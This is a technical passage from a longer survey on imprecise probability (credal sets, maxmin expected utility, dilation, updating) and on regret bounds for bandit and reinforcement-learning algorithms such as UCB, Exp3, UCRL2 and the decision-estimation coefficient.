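Setting $f=2g$ gives $L(g)\le p\cdot g$, and setting $f=0$ gives the reverse, so $L(g)=p\cdot g$ and therefore $L(f)\le p\cdot f$ for every $f$. By monotonicity, $L$ is nonnegative on the gamble that pays 1 on a single outcome, so no entry of $p$ is negative. The shift property gives $L(1)=1$ and $L(-1)=-1$, so the entries of $p$ add up to 1. Hence $p$ is a probability distribution in $K$ that attains the value $L(g)$. The set is unique because a plane separates any closed convex set from a distribution outside it. The corresponding gamble has a lower expected value under that distribution than under any member of the set. The argument is similar on a compact space of destinies, where the Riesz theorem turns the linear functional into a measure.

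*Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) uses this correspondence in the finite case and notes that linear programming computes the lower expectation efficiently.

The values of all gambles determine the credal set, but the probabilities of events do not always do so. Suppose an urn of ten balls contains either 2 red, 3 black and 5 yellow, or 4 red, 2 black and 4 yellow. Either way, there are two more yellow balls than black ones, so a gamble that pays 1 on yellow and loses 1 on black has an expected value of exactly 0.2. Now suppose someone recorded only the range of each colour's probability: 0.2 to 0.4 for red, 0.2 to 0.3 for black, and 0.4 to 0.5 for yellow. These ranges also allow 3 red, 3 black and 4 yellow, so the gamble's expected value could be as low as 0.1.

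### Beliefs as prices

Bruno de Finetti had defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith questioned whether the buying and selling prices must be equal, and in 1991 Peter Walley built a general theory without that assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Walley's *lower prevision* of a gamble is the supremum of the prices a person would pay for it, and the *upper prevision* is the infimum of the prices at which they would sell it. For a bet on black in Ellsberg's urn, the lower prevision is 0 and the upper prevision is 2/3, and at any price in between the person neither buys nor sells.

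Traders call the gap between the two prices a bid-ask spread. The online post *Imprecise Probability I* suggests that the spread measures how adversarial a situation is. For example, the spread on a company's shares widens before it announces its earnings, which protects those who quote prices against traders who know more.

The prices a person would pay for different gambles must still be consistent with each other. Course slides from NC State (2022) give an example with three outcomes, blue, green and red. One gamble pays 0, 10 and 5 on them, and another pays 9, 0 and 5. A person willing to pay 5 for the first gamble and 6 for the second would pay 11 for a pair that never returns more than 10. Reducing the price of 6 to 4 removes this sure loss. Walley's requirement of *coherence* is stricter. A person who then says they would pay at most 8 for the pair avoids a sure loss but violates coherence,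 because their separate prices of 5 and 4 already commit them to paying 9.

Buying prices avoid sure loss exactly when some probability distribution gives every gamble an expected value at least as high as its price. They are coherent exactly when each price equals the lowest expected value that any such distribution gives the gamble. NC State gives the corresponding theorem for upper probabilities. Walley's account of betting and Levi's account of belief therefore use the same mathematics.

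In a survey of Walley's theory, Miranda adds a third representation, the set of gambles that a person finds desirable. It can distinguish between gambles that have the same lower expectation. For example, a free bet on black can never lose and might win, but its lower expectation is 0, the same as that of not betting. A set of desirable gambles can include the free bet and leave out not betting. *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026) answers some of Walley's criticisms of credal sets by replacing the single set of distributions with a collection of constraints on probabilities.

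### What maximin assumes about preferences

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences come from applying maximin to a credal set. The options in their theory are *acts*, which assign to each state of the world a lottery over outcomes. To mix two acts is to mix their lotteries state by state. They used six axioms:

- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
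- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same constant act does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
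- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent among all acts.

The theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in its final form in 1989, states that the first five axioms hold exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a nonempty closed convex set $C$ of probability measures such that

$$f\succsim g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C}\int u(g)\,dP .$$

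The sixth axiom makes $C$ unique. The measures need only be finitely additive, because the theorem allows infinitely many states and does not assume the compactness that ruled out the "take the limit" functional.

Savage-style theories have a stronger independence axiom, which allows mixing with any act. The urn shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it. A bet on red is better than a bet on black. But if a fair coin decides whether the player gets the original bet or a bet on yellow, the mixture of red and yellow guarantees only 1/6, while the mixture of black and yellow guarantees 1/3. The preference reverses because yellow hedges black, which a constant act cannot do.

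The proof shows that the preferences define a functional on utilities with the four properties above. Certainty-independence gives homogeneity and the shift property, and uncertainty aversion gives superadditivity. A separating plane then gives a probability measure for each gamble, as in the finite case.

Uncertainty aversion is the most questionable axiom when an adversary is present. Bets on black and yellow are each worth 0, but under the axiom a coin toss between them is worth exactly 1/3. That is right only if the contents of the urn can't depend on the coin. Appel and Kosoy excluded randomising policies partly because of the same doubt.

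### Rival rules for choosing

Maximin ranks every pair of options, even when which one is better depends on the distribution chosen from the credal set. Levi and Walley preferred rules that may leave several options permissible. Under Levi's *E-admissibility*, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. Under Walley's *maximality*, it is permissible unless some single alternative is better under every distribution. In Ellsberg's first choice, both rules permit either red or black, since red is better if $\lambda<1/3$ and black is better if $\lambda>1/3$. The rules therefore allow the common pattern of choices, but they don't explain why it is common.

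The three rules give different answers when a coin's bias is completely unknown. Suppose a player may bet on heads to win 1, bet on tails to win 1, or take 0.40 for certain. Maximin picks the 0.40. E-admissibility forbids it, because whatever the bias, one of the bets is worth at least 0.50. Maximality permits it, because neither bet is better than 0.40 under every bias. If the player can also toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, that option is worth 0.50 under every bias, so all three rules reject the 0.40. In general, maximality and E-admissibility allow the same choices once the player may randomise among finitely many options.

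Ingrid's refusal to bet against Omega has the same structure. Under every distribution in her set, some bet has a higher expected value than declining, so E-admissibility would require her to bet, and she would lose. Maximin and maximality both allow her to decline.

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no rule for imprecise beliefs handles sequences of bets properly. His example uses two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both earns 5 for certain, but an agent that applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both. Defenders of imprecise beliefs replied that some rules do forbid refusing both, and Elga conceded this in an erratum. The simplest repair is to compare plans for the whole sequence, because taking both has a lower expectation of 5 and refusing both has a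 lower expectation of 0.

Infra-Bayesian regret requires each policy's value to be a single number, which maximin provides, unlike the more permissive rules. Maximin also makes learning pessimistic, which is a separate difficulty.

### When new evidence reverses a preference

Comparing plans works only if the agent will carry them out. Suppose a player has chosen "black or yellow", with its guarantee of 2/3, over "red or yellow", with 1/3. Someone draws the ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The usual way to update a credal set is to condition every member by Bayes' rule, which gives

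$$P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{\lambda}{\frac13+\lambda},\qquad P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{\frac13}{\frac13+\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 2/3, the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3 and that of red falls from 1 to 1/3. Betting on black now guarantees 0 and betting on red guarantees 1/3, so the preference reverses, and the player would pay 0.30 to switch from black to red. Judged from the start, a plan that includes this payment guarantees only about 0.03, whereas keeping the original bet would have guaranteed 2/3.

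The reversal happens because Murphy chooses again after the announcement. The worst case for black is now $\lambda=0$, an urn with 60 yellow balls and no black ones. In that urn the original bet would have won on yellow with probability 2/3, which made up for the missing black balls. Conditioning discards those winnings when it rules out yellow.

No conditioning rule can avoid this if it uses only the outcomes that remain possible. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) considers a similar urn of 120 balls with two versions of the choice, one in which yellow pays 0 on either bet and one in which it pays 1. In terms of Ellsberg's urn, the best plan is to bet on red if yellow pays 0 and on black if yellow pays 1. Once the player hears "not yellow", the two versions offer identical bets, so a rule that ignores what yellow pays must give the same answer in both. For instance, one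 alternative rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. This leaves $\lambda=2/3$ and favours black, which is wrong when yellow pays 0. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) concludes more generally that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update for imprecise probabilities. The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of what the agent would have received on yellow in a constant term, which, as Aryal and colleagues note, an a-measure has and a probability distribution lacks.

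### Dilation

Conditioning can also make a belief less precise whatever the agent observes, which is known as *dilation*. Roger White gave an example in 2010. Let $X$ be a proposition about which you know nothing. A friend writes whichever is true, $X$ or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the markings that would show which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. If the coin lands with $X$ showing, the probability of heads under each distribution in the credal set becomes that distribution's probability for $X$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the negation is showing, it becomes one minus that probability, so the range is the same.

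A bet that costs 0.40 and pays 1 on heads has a guaranteed expected gain of 0.10 before you look, but afterwards its expected loss could be as much as 0.40. An agent that foresees this would pay not to look, although for an ordinary Bayesian free information never has negative expected value.

One reply is that the two possible observations leave different sets of distributions, even though the interval for heads is the same. Each distribution in the original set is updated sensibly, since someone confident of $X$ should take its appearance as evidence for heads. This explains why the interval widens, but an agent that conditions and then applies maximin still loses by looking. An agent that could commit to betting on heads whatever it saw would lose nothing by looking.

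Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, study conditioning with *domain theory*, a mathematics of partial information developed for computer science. They order credal sets by reverse inclusion, so that smaller sets carry more information and single distributions carry the most. They prove that the map from a credal set to its intervals of conditional probabilities is continuous in this order, so successively better approximations of the set give successively better approximations of the intervals. If the set has finitely many corners, checking those is enough to find the intervals. The set for Ellsberg's urn has two corners, $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=2/3$. Continuity also implies that if two agents make the same observation, the one who started with the smaller set never ends up with the wider interval. This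 is compatible with dilation, which concerns one agent's beliefs before and after an observation.

### Rectangular sets and their cost

Epstein and Schneider (2003) took dynamic consistency as an axiom and derived the credal sets for which conditioning every member never causes a reversal. They call these sets *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the observations with other members' probabilities conditional on each observation always gives a distribution in the set. One can then compute the worst case backwards, by finding the worst continuation after each observation and then the worst probabilities for the observations.

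The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular. The probability of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, but each value of one goes with a single value of the other. Making the set rectangular means allowing every combination, so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the player knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The minimum probability of "black or yellow" is now 0, while that of "red or yellow" is still 1/3, so the player prefers to bet on "red or yellow" from the start. This removes the reversal, but it also removes Ellsberg's pattern. In White's example, the same change would make the probability of heads range from 0 to 1 before anyone looks, discarding the agent's knowledge that the coin is fair.

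Rectangularity can also prevent learning. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent observes every toss, the smallest rectangular set containing these possibilities also lets the probability vary from toss to toss within that range. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss can still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Epstein and Schneider argue that dynamic consistency is intuitive in a wide range of situations. A rectangular set is reasonable where the environment can change at each step, but it is a poor model of a fixed unknown that the agent hopes to discover.

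### Can a very wide credal set learn?

Even without rectangularity, a credal set may be too wide to learn from evidence. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013), Rinard considers an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. Some philosophers hold that a person with no evidence should let the probability $p$ of "all green" range over the whole interval from 0 to 1. After one green marble, Bayes' rule changes $p$ to

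$$\frac{p}{0.1+0.9\,p}.$$

This function maps 0 to 0, 1 to 1, and the interval between them onto itself. The range is therefore unchanged after one green marble or four billion. Removing the endpoints does not help, because the function still maps the remaining interval onto itself.

Rinard's second argument against such wide intervals doesn't involve learning. You should be more confident of drawing green from an urn you know is all green than from one you know nothing about. So no distribution in your set should assign probability 1 to drawing green from the second urn.

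Levi had noticed the learning problem by 1980, and Walley accepted it. Walley regarded the full interval as a trivial model of complete ignorance and recommended priors that are close to it but do learn. If $p$ starts between 0.01 and 0.99, each green marble multiplies the odds of "all green" by 10, and four of them raise the lower end to about 0.99. Rinard objects that any exact endpoint is arbitrary, since 0.001 could replace 0.01, and proposes reading an interval as a true but incomplete description of a person's belief, which rules out only the values outside it. This describes human beliefs more accurately, but an algorithm still needs definite endpoints.

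Another reply changes the update rule so that it drops distributions that made the evidence very improbable. Suppose it drops any distribution that gave the evidence less than a tenth of the highest probability that any member gave it. After four green marbles, only priors with $p$ of about 0.1 or more remain, and all of them now give "all green" a probability above 0.99. The threshold is again a choice, and dropping distributions can bring back the preference reversals.

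Infra-Bayesianism's prior over hypotheses avoids the problem for Rinard's urn. If "all green" and "a tenth green" each start with a definite positive probability, the agent learns which is true in the usual way. Within a single hypothesis, however, the range of probabilities may never narrow. Under "every other bit is 0", the probability that the next unconstrained bit is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, however many bits the agent has seen. The agent can learn a pattern in those bits only through another hypothesis in the prior.

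## Regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning, 1985 to 2021

Learnability means that an agent's regret vanishes as the agent becomes more patient, but the definition doesn't limit how patient the agent must be. A *regret bound* provides such a limit through a function $f(T)$ that caps a particular algorithm's total regret over $T$ rounds in every environment of a given class. If $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round tends to zero, and the growth rate of $f(T)$ shows how soon it becomes small.

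These bounds are usually stated for undiscounted reward over a fixed number of rounds, but they also carry over to discounted reward. If the total regret after $t$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt t$ for every $t$, the discounted regret is at most about $0.9\,C\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. A discount factor $\gamma$ therefore acts like a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds.

### Exploring first and then committing

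The simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner pulls one of $K$ arms and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from a fixed distribution that belongs to that arm. The learner doesn't know the distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Gelb's bird with its three levers faces a bandit with three arms. If $\mu(a)$ is the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ is the highest mean, and $a_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$, the expected regret is

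$$R(T)=T\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

Always pulling the arm with the best average reward so far can lead to regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds $T$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner that tries each arm once gets 0 from the better arm with probability 1/4. In that case it never pulls that arm again and loses 1/4 in expectation in every later round, so its expected regret is at least about $T/16$.

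*Explore-then-commit* avoids this by pulling each arm $N$ times before settling on the one with the highest average. The choice of $N$ depends on how far an average can stray from the true mean. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits this for the average $\bar\mu$ of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1:

$$P\big(|\bar\mu-\mu|\ge r\big)\le 2e^{-2nr^2}.$$

Setting $r=\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ makes the right-hand side $2/T^4$. A failure can add at most $T$ to the regret, so failures this rare barely change its expected value.

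Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses this to bound the regret with two arms. Exploration costs at most $N$, since only pulls of the worse arm lose anything. If both averages are within $r$ of their means, the arm that looks better is at most $2r$ worse than the best one. The total regret is therefore at most

$$N+2T\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{N}} .$$

The first term grows with $N$ and the second shrinks. They balance when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, which gives regret of the same order. With $K$ arms, the regret is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. Foster and Rakhlin prove essentially the same rate for *ε-greedy*, which explores throughout by pulling a random arm with a small fixed probability in each round.

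No schedule that fixes the exploration in advance can achieve worst-case regret of lower order than $T^{2/3}$. After $N$ exploratory pulls, a learner can't reliably detect a difference in means much smaller than $1/\sqrt N$, and choosing the wrong arm at that difference adds regret of about $T/\sqrt N$. If the difference is large, the exploration adds regret of about $N$. For any $N$, the larger of these two quantities is at least $T^{2/3}$. A learner that knew the difference beforehand could choose $N$ to suit it and have much lower regret, which suggests using the observed rewards to decide when to stop exploring.

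### Optimism and the upper confidence bound

The *upper confidence bound* rule, UCB, pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a)=\bar\mu_t(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm $a$ so far and $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is its average reward. This is an instance of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, the principle of acting as if the world were as good as the data plausibly allow. An arm can score highly because it has paid well or because the learner has rarely tried it. If the optimism is justified, the learner earns a high reward. If not, the learner gets evidence that lowers the arm's score.

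Suppose every average is within its margin of the true mean. Then

$$\mu^*\le \mathrm{UCB}_t(a^*)\le \mathrm{UCB}_t(a_t)\le \mu(a_t)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_t(a_t)}},$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm. The middle inequality holds because the rule chose $a_t$. So the loss in each round is at most twice the margin of the chosen arm, and that margin shrinks every time the learner pulls the arm. Since $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n\le 2\sqrt n$, an arm with $n$ pulls contributes at most $4\sqrt{2n\log T}$, apart from its first pull. The sum over arms is largest when they share the $T$ pulls equally, which gives

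$$R(T)\le K+4\sqrt{2KT\log T}$$

plus a negligible term for failures.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed number of rewards, but here the number of pulls depends on the rewards themselves. Slivkins therefore imagines each arm's rewards written in advance on a tape, which the learner reads one cell at a time. The inequality applies to the first $j$ cells of each tape for every $j$. The failure probabilities over all arms and all $j$ add up to at most $2/T^2$.

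At $T=1{,}000{,}000$, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, so ignoring constants and logarithms, UCB has a tenth of the regret of explore-then-commit. The constants narrow the gap. For two arms, the proofs above bound the regret by about 91,000 for explore-then-commit with the best choice of $N$, and by about 30,000 for UCB. UCB's advantage grows with $T$.

The same inequality gives a stronger result when the arms differ clearly. If an arm's mean is $\Delta$ below the best, UCB stops pulling it once its margin falls below $\Delta/2$, after about $8\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls. These pulls add $8\log T/\Delta$ to the regret. For the bird, whose levers give a seed with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the regret comes to about 460 seeds over a million presses, out of the 900,000 it could expect from the best lever.

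Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced upper confidence indices in 1985. They also proved that regret must grow at least logarithmically for any algorithm that does well on all bandits of a standard kind. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer gave the finite-time analysis of UCB in 2002.

### The best possible rate

To show that every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem, suppose each arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. Detecting this difference takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls of each arm, or $K/\varepsilon^2$ in all, which is about $T$ when $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/T}$. For at least one choice of the good arm, the learner therefore misses it in a constant fraction of rounds. Each miss adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the expected regret, so the total is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

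UCB is thus optimal up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, which Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck later removed by modifying the margin. The lower bound applies to the hardest bandit for each $T$, in which the difference between arms shrinks as $T$ grows, so it is compatible with logarithmic regret on any fixed bandit.

### Linear bandits

With a million arms and a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is a million, so the bound is useless. A better bound is possible only if pulling one arm gives the learner information about others. In a *linear bandit*, each arm is a vector $a$ of $d$ known features, and its mean reward is $\theta\cdot a$ for an unknown vector $\theta$. The learner estimates $\theta$ by least squares and keeps every value of $\theta$ that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. These values form an ellipsoid, which replaces the separate margins in UCB. For each arm, the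 learner finds the highest mean reward that any $\theta$ in the ellipsoid gives, then pulls the arm for which this value is largest.

The regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of arms. With ten features and a million rounds, that is about 10,000. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade proved in 2008 that this dependence on $d$ and $T$ is the best possible in general. The guarantee requires the rewards to be exactly linear in the chosen features, which is a realizability assumption.

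### Rewards chosen by an adversary

An *adversarial bandit* drops the assumption that each arm has a distribution. An adversary fills in a table of rewards $r_t(a)$ for every round and arm before play begins. The learner's regret is now relative to the best single arm in hindsight:

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t).$$

A deterministic learner cannot keep regret low against an adversary who knows its rule. In each round, the adversary can assign reward 0 to the arm the learner will pull and 1 to all the others. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed arm earns at least $T(1-1/K)$. Randomisation solves this problem because the adversary cannot foresee the learner's choices, just as a hidden coin would let Ingrid profit from Omega's questions.

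Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed such an algorithm, *Exp3*. It pulls arm $a$ with probability $p_t(a)$, starting from equal probabilities. After each round it estimates every arm's reward from the one it saw:

$$\hat r_t(a)=1-\frac{1-r_t(a)}{p_t(a)}\ \text{ if } a=a_t,\qquad \hat r_t(a)=1\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The division by $p_t(a)$ makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not pull the arm, so the estimate is correct on average. Exp3 then multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta\hat r_t(a)}$ and rescales them to add up to 1. A large step size $\eta$ makes it learn faster but react more to noise. Its regret is at most

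$$\frac{\log K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{2},$$

where the second term comes from the variance of the estimates. The best $\eta$ gives $\sqrt{2KT\log K}$, or about 1,700 for two arms and a million rounds.

This is far below the 30,000 from the short proof for UCB, and it requires no assumption about distributions. UCB still does better when one arm is clearly best, because its regret is then logarithmic. More importantly, the best fixed arm may be a poor standard. On the alternating coin, a learner that guesses right half the time has no regret by this measure, because always guessing heads is also right half the time.

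### Reinforcement learning and the way back

In reinforcement learning, actions also affect what the agent can do later. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learner with the highest long-run average reward that any policy achieves. They define the *diameter* of a process as

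$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

A process is *communicating* if $D$ is finite, so that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, extends optimism to whole processes:

1. From its counts, it estimates the mean reward and transition probabilities for every state and action, with a margin of error for each.
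2. Among all processes within those margins, it finds one with the highest achievable average reward, along with a nearly optimal policy for it.
3. It follows that policy until it has doubled its number of visits to some state-action pair, and then starts again from the first step.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, its regret is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The diameter enters because it limits the cost of being in the wrong state. An agent in the worst state can reach the best one in $D$ steps on average and loses at most 1 per step on the way. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) identifies this as the main reason that the diameter appears in such proofs, and replaces travel time with the reward lost while travelling, which can be smaller. Estimating a distribution over $S$ next states from $n$ visits leaves an error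 of about $\sqrt{S/n}$, and each unit of error costs up to $D$. Adding these costs over $SA$ state-action pairs, as in the proof for UCB, gives $D\sqrt S\cdot\sqrt{SAT}=DS\sqrt{AT}$.

Jaksch and colleagues also proved a lower bound of $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ for any algorithm. The constants in the upper bound are large enough that, with ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta=0.05$, it exceeds the trivial bound of $T$ until about 12 billion steps. Zihan Zhang and Xiangyang Ji matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors in 2019, but their algorithm was not practical to compute. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) obtained the optimal rate with a practical algorithm.

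A trap makes the diameter infinite because no policy leads out of it. With traps, no regret bound can grow more slowly than $T$, because any learner choosing between heaven and hell loses at least about $T/2$ in one of the two environments.

An infinite diameter can result from a trap, or from a state that the agent can never enter, which is harmless in itself. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a three-state example in which an optimistic UCRL-type learner keeps choosing a poor action because it might lead to such a state, and so has linear regret. A modified algorithm called SCAL learns the optimal policy, given a limit on how much better one state can be than another. So learning requires that mistakes cause only limited loss, and a finite diameter is one way to ensure this.

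### Averaging regret over a prior

All the bounds so far hold for every environment in a class. *Bayesian regret* is instead the average of a policy's regret over a prior $\zeta$:

$$\mathrm{BReg}(\pi,\zeta,\gamma)=\sum_i \zeta(\mu_i)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu_i,\gamma).$$

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that, for a countable class of environments and a prior $\zeta$ that gives each one positive probability, a family of policies has vanishing Bayesian regret exactly when its regret vanishes in every environment. One direction holds because regret is never negative, so the regret in $\mu_i$ is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $\zeta(\mu_i)$. The other holds because the environments outside a large enough finite set have arbitrarily small total probability, and regret is at most 1 in each. Since Bayes-optimal policies minimise Bayesian regret,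 they learn any such class that is learnable, which is Gelb's result.

The equivalence does not preserve rates, because an environment with prior probability 0.001 can have a thousand times the average regret. For bandits, however, *posterior sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, has a bound that holds for every prior. In each round, the learner pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best arm, given the data so far. Foster and Rakhlin present a proof by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy that the Bayesian regret of this method is at most $\sqrt{KT\log K}$ if the environment is drawn from the prior. The bound holds because the learner must also gain information about which arm is best in rounds with high expected regret, and the total information to be gained is at most $\log K$.

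Foster and Rakhlin also note that, under suitable technical conditions, the Bayesian regret of the best algorithm under the hardest prior equals the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve. A lower bound on Bayesian regret under one well-chosen prior is therefore also a lower bound on every algorithm's worst-case regret.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Optimism doesn't work for every class of problems. Suppose exactly one of a thousand levers gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The learner can also spend a round reading a notice that identifies the good lever but gives no reward. An optimistic learner never reads the notice, because any untried lever might give a higher reward, so it may try hundreds of levers. It would do better to read the notice first.

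Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, defined a quantity that measures this trade-off between reward and information. In each round, a learner makes a decision $\pi$ (an arm, or the policy for a whole episode) and receives a reward and an observation. A model $M$ assigns to each decision a distribution $M(\pi)$ over what the learner receives, with mean reward $f^M(\pi)$, and $\pi_M$ is the best decision under $M$. For a class $\mathcal M$ of models and a current estimate $\overline M$, the *decision-estimation coefficient* is

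$$\mathrm{dec}_\lambda(\mathcal M,\overline M)=\inf_{p}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)-\lambda\,D_H^2\big(M(\pi),\overline M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2$ for finitely many outcomes, measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. In the definition of the coefficient, the learner picks a distribution $p$ over decisions, and an opponent picks the true model. The coefficient is the learner's regret minus a credit for decisions whose results would show that the estimate is wrong. The weight on this credit is $\lambda$, which Foster and colleagues write as $\gamma$.

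This gives an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round, the learner updates its estimate and draws a decision from the minimising $p$. By the definition, its regret in that round is at most the coefficient plus $\lambda$ times the squared error of its estimate. Hence

$$R(T)\le T\cdot\sup_{\overline M}\mathrm{dec}_\lambda(\mathcal M,\overline M)+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{Est}(T),$$

where $\mathrm{Est}(T)$ is the total estimation error. For a bandit with $K$ arms, the coefficient is about $K/\lambda$. For a finite class, estimation methods keep the error near $\log|\mathcal M|$, and the best $\lambda$ then gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal M|}$.

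Foster and colleagues also proved lower bounds for every algorithm in terms of the coefficient. A single quantity thus covers ordinary and linear bandits, reinforcement learning, and problems with hidden states. The lower bound is $\sqrt{KT}$ for ordinary bandits, as expected, and it implies that some classes require a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. For linear bandits it is only $\sqrt{dT}$, below the true $d\sqrt T$, because it leaves out the difficulty of estimation. In 2023 Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han brought the upper and lower bounds closer with a *constrained* version of the coefficient, which considers only the models that the learner's decisions would barely distinguish from the estimate.

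All of these upper bounds assume that $\mathcal M$ contains the true model.

### Why agnostic guarantees rarely extend beyond prediction

A learner can satisfy a regret bound for a class of environments and still behave absurdly outside that class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner with one good action and one bad one, whose rewards it knows, and a class that contains only bandits. The learner plays the bad action as long as its observations alternate, then switches permanently to the good one. In any bandit with two possible observations, the alternation breaks after about two rounds on average in the worst case, so the learner's total regret stays below a small constant. But in an environment outside the class where the observations alternate forever, the learner always plays the bad action.

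A Bayes-optimal agent avoids this failure if it knows that its actions don't affect the observations. If it doesn't know this, then under some priors, Morse code messages can deceive it for a substantial part of its life by repeatedly promising a reward for playing the bad action a while longer.

Supervised learning has guarantees that hold even when none of the hypotheses is true. Suppose a learner has a million candidate predictors and wants to know the error rate of each to within 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 88,000 independent examples suffice with probability 95%, even if none of the predictors is accurate. The learner can then choose one that is within 0.02 of the best. This works because every example can be used to test all million predictors.

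An agent can evaluate a policy only from data where it acted as that policy would have. Suppose a lock has 20 two-position switches, which are set one after another, and gives no sign of progress until the last is set. A random attempt matches any given sequence of settings with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A learner that knows nothing else about the lock needs on the order of a million attempts to do as well as the best sequence, and each extra switch doubles that number.

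Environments that react to the agent cause a further difficulty. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 and leaves the other with 0. The opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Exp3 will soon defect, and from then on defecting is the best reply to the opponent's moves. Its regret, calculated from those moves, stays low even though it earns about 0.2 a round and always cooperating would have earned 0.6. Measuring regret against what a different policy would have earned, given how the opponent would have reacted to it, corrects the comparison, but the opponent's permanent defection is then a trap.

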